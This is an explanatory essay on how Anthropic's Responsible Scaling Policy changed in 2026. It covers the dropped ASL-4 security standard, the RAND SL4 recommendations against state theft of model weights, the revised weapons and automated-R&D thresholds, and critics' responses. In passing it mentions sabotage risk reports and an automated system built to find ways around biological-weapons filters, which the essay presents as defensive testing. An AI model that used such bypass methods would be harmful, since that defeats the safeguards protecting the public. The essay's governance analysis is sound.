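The same logic applied to later models until February 2026. Anthropic could release a notably more capable model under ASL-3 only if it judged the model to be far enough below both CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5.

The policy let Anthropic rule out both AI R&D thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of the two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Once a model could, the company had to assess the thresholds themselves.

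On 10 February 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had said the same in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, its reports on each model's testing. Because of this difficulty, Anthropic had committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February as well.

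AI R&D-4 did not require ASL-4 security, so these doubts matter here only as indirect evidence about AI R&D-5. A model that can't replace a junior researcher seems unlikely to double the pace of AI progress, so a confident finding that a model was below the lower threshold would be strong evidence that it was below the higher one too. As that finding became less certain, Anthropic needed more evidence about acceleration itself. A model might speed up research considerably without being able to do every part of one person's job.

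Anthropic's public log of policy updates records no move to ASL-4 protections before version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, two weeks after the statement about Opus 4.6.

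## State-level protection since 2026: a recommendation and a research goal

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and gave up its plan to write an ASL-4 standard. It kept the ASL labels only for the safeguards it already had. Anthropic explained in an appendix that it had found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It preferred to describe what argument a developer should make about the risk from its models, and which attackers that argument should cover. Anthropic now recommends protection against states to the whole industry, but doesn't promise to follow that recommendation alone. It also made such protection a subject for its own research.

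Anthropic had already written ASL-3 in more general terms, so a concern about rigidity may explain why it didn't list the controls for ASL-4, but not why it stopped committing to the outcome.

Its reason was competition. The level of catastrophic risk depends on every leading developer, and Anthropic argued that if one paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

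### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans to do

Version 3.0 lists Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations for the industry. Three of its four thresholds involve the theft of weights:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Security it recommends to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
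| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Roughly RAND SL4 |
| Automated research and development (R&D) in key fields, such as AI itself | Complete "moonshot" security research and monitor all critical AI development, among other goals | Roughly RAND SL4, plus protection against malicious insiders with the highest access |

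The largest reduction is in the plan for novel weapons. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model that could help a state's weapons programme to need ASL-4 security. It now promises only ASL-3-strength protections for such a model, and ASL-3 does not cover attacks by a state that specifically targets the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the research blog of the AI governance organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic had weakened its future security commitments without lowering its existing protections. They treated SL4 as the new name for the ASL-4 security standard, which is a reasonable inference, although Anthropic's one-line definition of ASL-4 did not specify a RAND level.

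The recommendations are more specific than anything Anthropic had written about ASL-4 since 2023. At the automated R&D threshold, for example, a developer should be able to argue that even its chief executive and most privileged engineers could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic had excluded insiders with much less access from the threats that ASL-3 was meant to stop.

### How the strongest attacker sets the level

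SL4 is only Anthropic's estimate of the security a developer would need. The level actually needed depends on the strongest plausible attacker outside any credible regime that enforces the same safety recommendations. Members of such a regime would not have to protect their weights from each other.

If the United States and China both joined one, an American developer could stop planning for Chinese intelligence and instead defend against the strongest state that had stayed out, which might have a much smaller cyber programme. If China stayed out, the developer would have to plan for everything China could do.

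Without a regime that includes the top cyber powers, this rule seems to require more than SL4, at least for automated R&D. SL4 should stop a leading state's standard operations but not its top-priority ones, and a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for those. Anthropic also recommends that developers make a strong argument that model theft won't significantly raise the risk of catastrophe, even from teams backed by top-tier states. It is hard to see how a developer could argue this if its defences couldn't withstand those states' best efforts. Anthropic didn't explain why SL4 would be enough.

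The exemption for members makes sense for accidents and terrorism, since a state that handles its own models safely would probably handle a stolen one safely. Anthropic also included a rapid disruption of the global balance of power in the automated R&D threshold. The exemption makes less sense for that danger, because a state could cause it with a stolen model while following every safety rule.

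### How the thresholds have changed since February

Anthropic has since rewritten both thresholds that lead to SL4. It changed the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. The newest version it lists is 3.4, in effect since 8 July.

| | Versions 3.0 to 3.2 | Versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
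| How much the model helps | Significantly | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from design to dissemination |
| How bad the weapon could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Point of comparison | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The new wording covers weapons that are less destructive but requires the model to be more capable. It resembles the working definition of CBRN-4 in version 2.1. The fixed point of comparison is an improvement, because without it each new model might seem to add little to what the previous one could do. Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

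Two weeks after the change, in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold. In September it concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed it either. Significant help was the test in version 3.0, so the finding on Mythos 5 would have been harder to defend under the old wording. It might still have been correct, because the help might not have extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The timing doesn't show why Anthropic made the change. Whether a model crossed the threshold also made little difference to the security of its weights, since a model that did would have needed only ASL-3-strength protections for more of its uses.

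For automated R&D, version 3.0 kept the old AI R&D-5 measure, which was two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic replaced this with two alternative tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI capabilities are improving at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation, and the trend could lead to further acceleration.

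Anthropic narrowed the second alternative in version 3.4. Progress must now also be double the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Suppose that rate was a ninefold gain in effective compute a year, but research has become harder and would now produce only a threefold gain without such help. If AI tools kept progress at ninefold, they would be doubling the current rate, because two years of threefold gains also make nine. That could have counted under version 3.1, but it doesn't under version 3.4, which would require an 81-fold gain in a year.

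Anthropic reasoned that steady progress gives little basis for expecting the runaway acceleration that the threshold should detect. But the threshold also sets the recommended level of security, and a model that doubles the pace of research would be well worth stealing even if other obstacles keep the effect from showing in the overall trend.

Neither threshold measures hacking ability. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 removed earlier references to cyber operations without explanation, perhaps because Anthropic now thought such operations unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

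### Whether Anthropic could have committed to SL4

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for its higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". As an example, it quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

Anthropic recommends SL4, and a quotation about SL5 doesn't show that SL4 is impossible. RAND was more confident about SL4, but its confidence concerned what an SL4 system would achieve once built. It doesn't prove that a company could build one quickly or cheaply.

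SL5 was a relevant example because Anthropic was discussing its higher levels in general, and its 2023 sketch of ASL-4 was probably closer to SL5 than to SL4. Even so, Anthropic could have set ASL-4 at SL4 and left SL5 for a later level. It said it had rejected defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, because that would undermine the spirit of the policy. But SL4 would not have been easy to meet, given RAND's benchmarks.

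The stronger argument against a solo commitment is that strict security slows research, so a company that accepts the delay alone may fall behind one that doesn't. The delay may also fail to keep the capability from a state, which could steal a comparable model from a less secure company if it can't get Anthropic's weights. This argument is much weaker if Anthropic's model is clearly the best in the world, because the state then has no equally good model to steal elsewhere.

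### When Anthropic would delay development

Appendix A contains an explicit commitment for roughly that case, which is the closest version 3 comes to promising SL4. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that it had contained catastrophic risk. It would delay development and deployment until it could make that argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

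Anthropic would also delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model could argue convincingly that it had contained the risk. Anthropic would then match or exceed their overall risk reduction. If only one competitor adopted a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make "a significant effort" to match it but would not necessarily delay.

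These commitments do not cover what may be the most likely situation. If Anthropic and two competitors were all within months of automating AI research, and one competitor had poor security, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would have no clear lead and not all of its competitors would have strong safeguards. The commitments also define "highly capable" only by the automated R&D threshold, so a model that could help design novel weapons but could not automate research would not trigger either promise to delay.

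Since version 3.1, Anthropic has made clear that it may pause in other circumstances too. In version 3.4, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is a useful statement of intent, but outsiders can't hold the company to a promise to consider pausing.

### Arguments over the change

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, expected people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the policy, he acknowledged that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, but said the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones.

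He is right that the older promises had an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, a footnote in version 2 said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. But Anthropic used to start with a strong commitment that it could weaken if competitors were careless, whereas it now starts with a weaker one that it strengthens if competitors are careful or if it has a clear lead. So without evidence about competitors, Anthropic now tends to be left with the weaker standard for state-level security.

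Williams and Freund disliked the update at first and became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: to keep its promise to pause even though it would fall behind, to keep the promise but use the exit, or to drop the promise and say why. They preferred the last. Using the exit would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Version 3 also reduces the pressure on Anthropic to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because crossing one no longer triggers such demanding requirements.

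They were concerned about what Anthropic had given up in exchange. They thought a pause would have been a credible signal that the company took the danger seriously, and that a report in which it admitted high risk while justifying a release would not get the same reaction. They worried that other developers might cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies. They also thought that if collective action was the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

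Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher, reading version 3.0 as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments" about model releases. He wrote that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. His criticism is somewhat unfair to the policy as a whole, because Anthropic did commit to maintaining its ASL-3 protections and to the delays in Appendix A. He is mostly right about theft by states, because outside the Appendix A cases Anthropic has no duty to reach SL4 before it trains or releases any model. The case for honesty about constraints would also be stronger if Anthropic had published an estimate of what SL4 would cost.

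Anthropic conceded that one company's idea of a good safety argument may differ greatly from another's, and that outside bodies should ultimately judge such arguments. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a highly capable model and had significant redactions. In version 3.2, on 29 April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

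### Security work under the Roadmap

Anthropic's current security plans are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. The goal most relevant to protection against states is the "moonshot" research, which Anthropic justified by saying the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target the company.

Anthropic planned in February to start one to three moonshot projects by 1 April, according to *Previous goals*, its archive of finished and revised targets. The candidates included a study of confidential computing for all model research, continuous vetting of staff in high-risk roles, and a system that would let researchers use models without direct access to the weights. By 2 April the company had chosen two projects.

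One was a small-scale imitation of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical controls. Anthropic wanted to learn how much such conditions would slow its work. It planned to list the necessary components and make a first estimate of costs and timelines by 15 May, but on 5 May it moved the date to 30 September to concentrate on more immediate security improvements. It also said that after early discussions it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

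In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of this goal. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to measure the lost productivity, and begun putting controls from its inventory into production. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, which suggests that it had become more optimistic about isolation, at least for running finished models. But it had not focused on the matching physical controls that the original goal included.

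The other project was a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype that runs on its production systems and extended cryptographic signing to all its internal traffic carrying model outputs. The signing caught one rare, harmless fault. This work would help reveal an intruder who had secretly altered or replaced a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

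Anthropic's broader security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. It already had this target date in May, when it moved staff and resources to the work. In October it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platform, because it was building more data centres of its own.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much protection a "strong majority" of such a list would provide. Anthropic set a much clearer test for its defences against misuse. It wanted an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, who earn rewards for finding them. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, ahead of schedule. The Roadmap has no comparable test of whether a skilled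 team could steal the weights.

Anthropic thinks its models could plausibly reach the automated R&D threshold as early as the beginning of 2027, up to six months before the deadline for the security improvements. It expects to have met most of its Roadmap goals by then, but none of those goals is to reach SL4.

Anthropic says in the Roadmap that it hopes and expects its current measures will keep the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", which is the ASL-3 aim. It doesn't claim there that it can stop a determined state, and it says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. The policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic must say whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended safeguards. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering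 the period up to 15 July.
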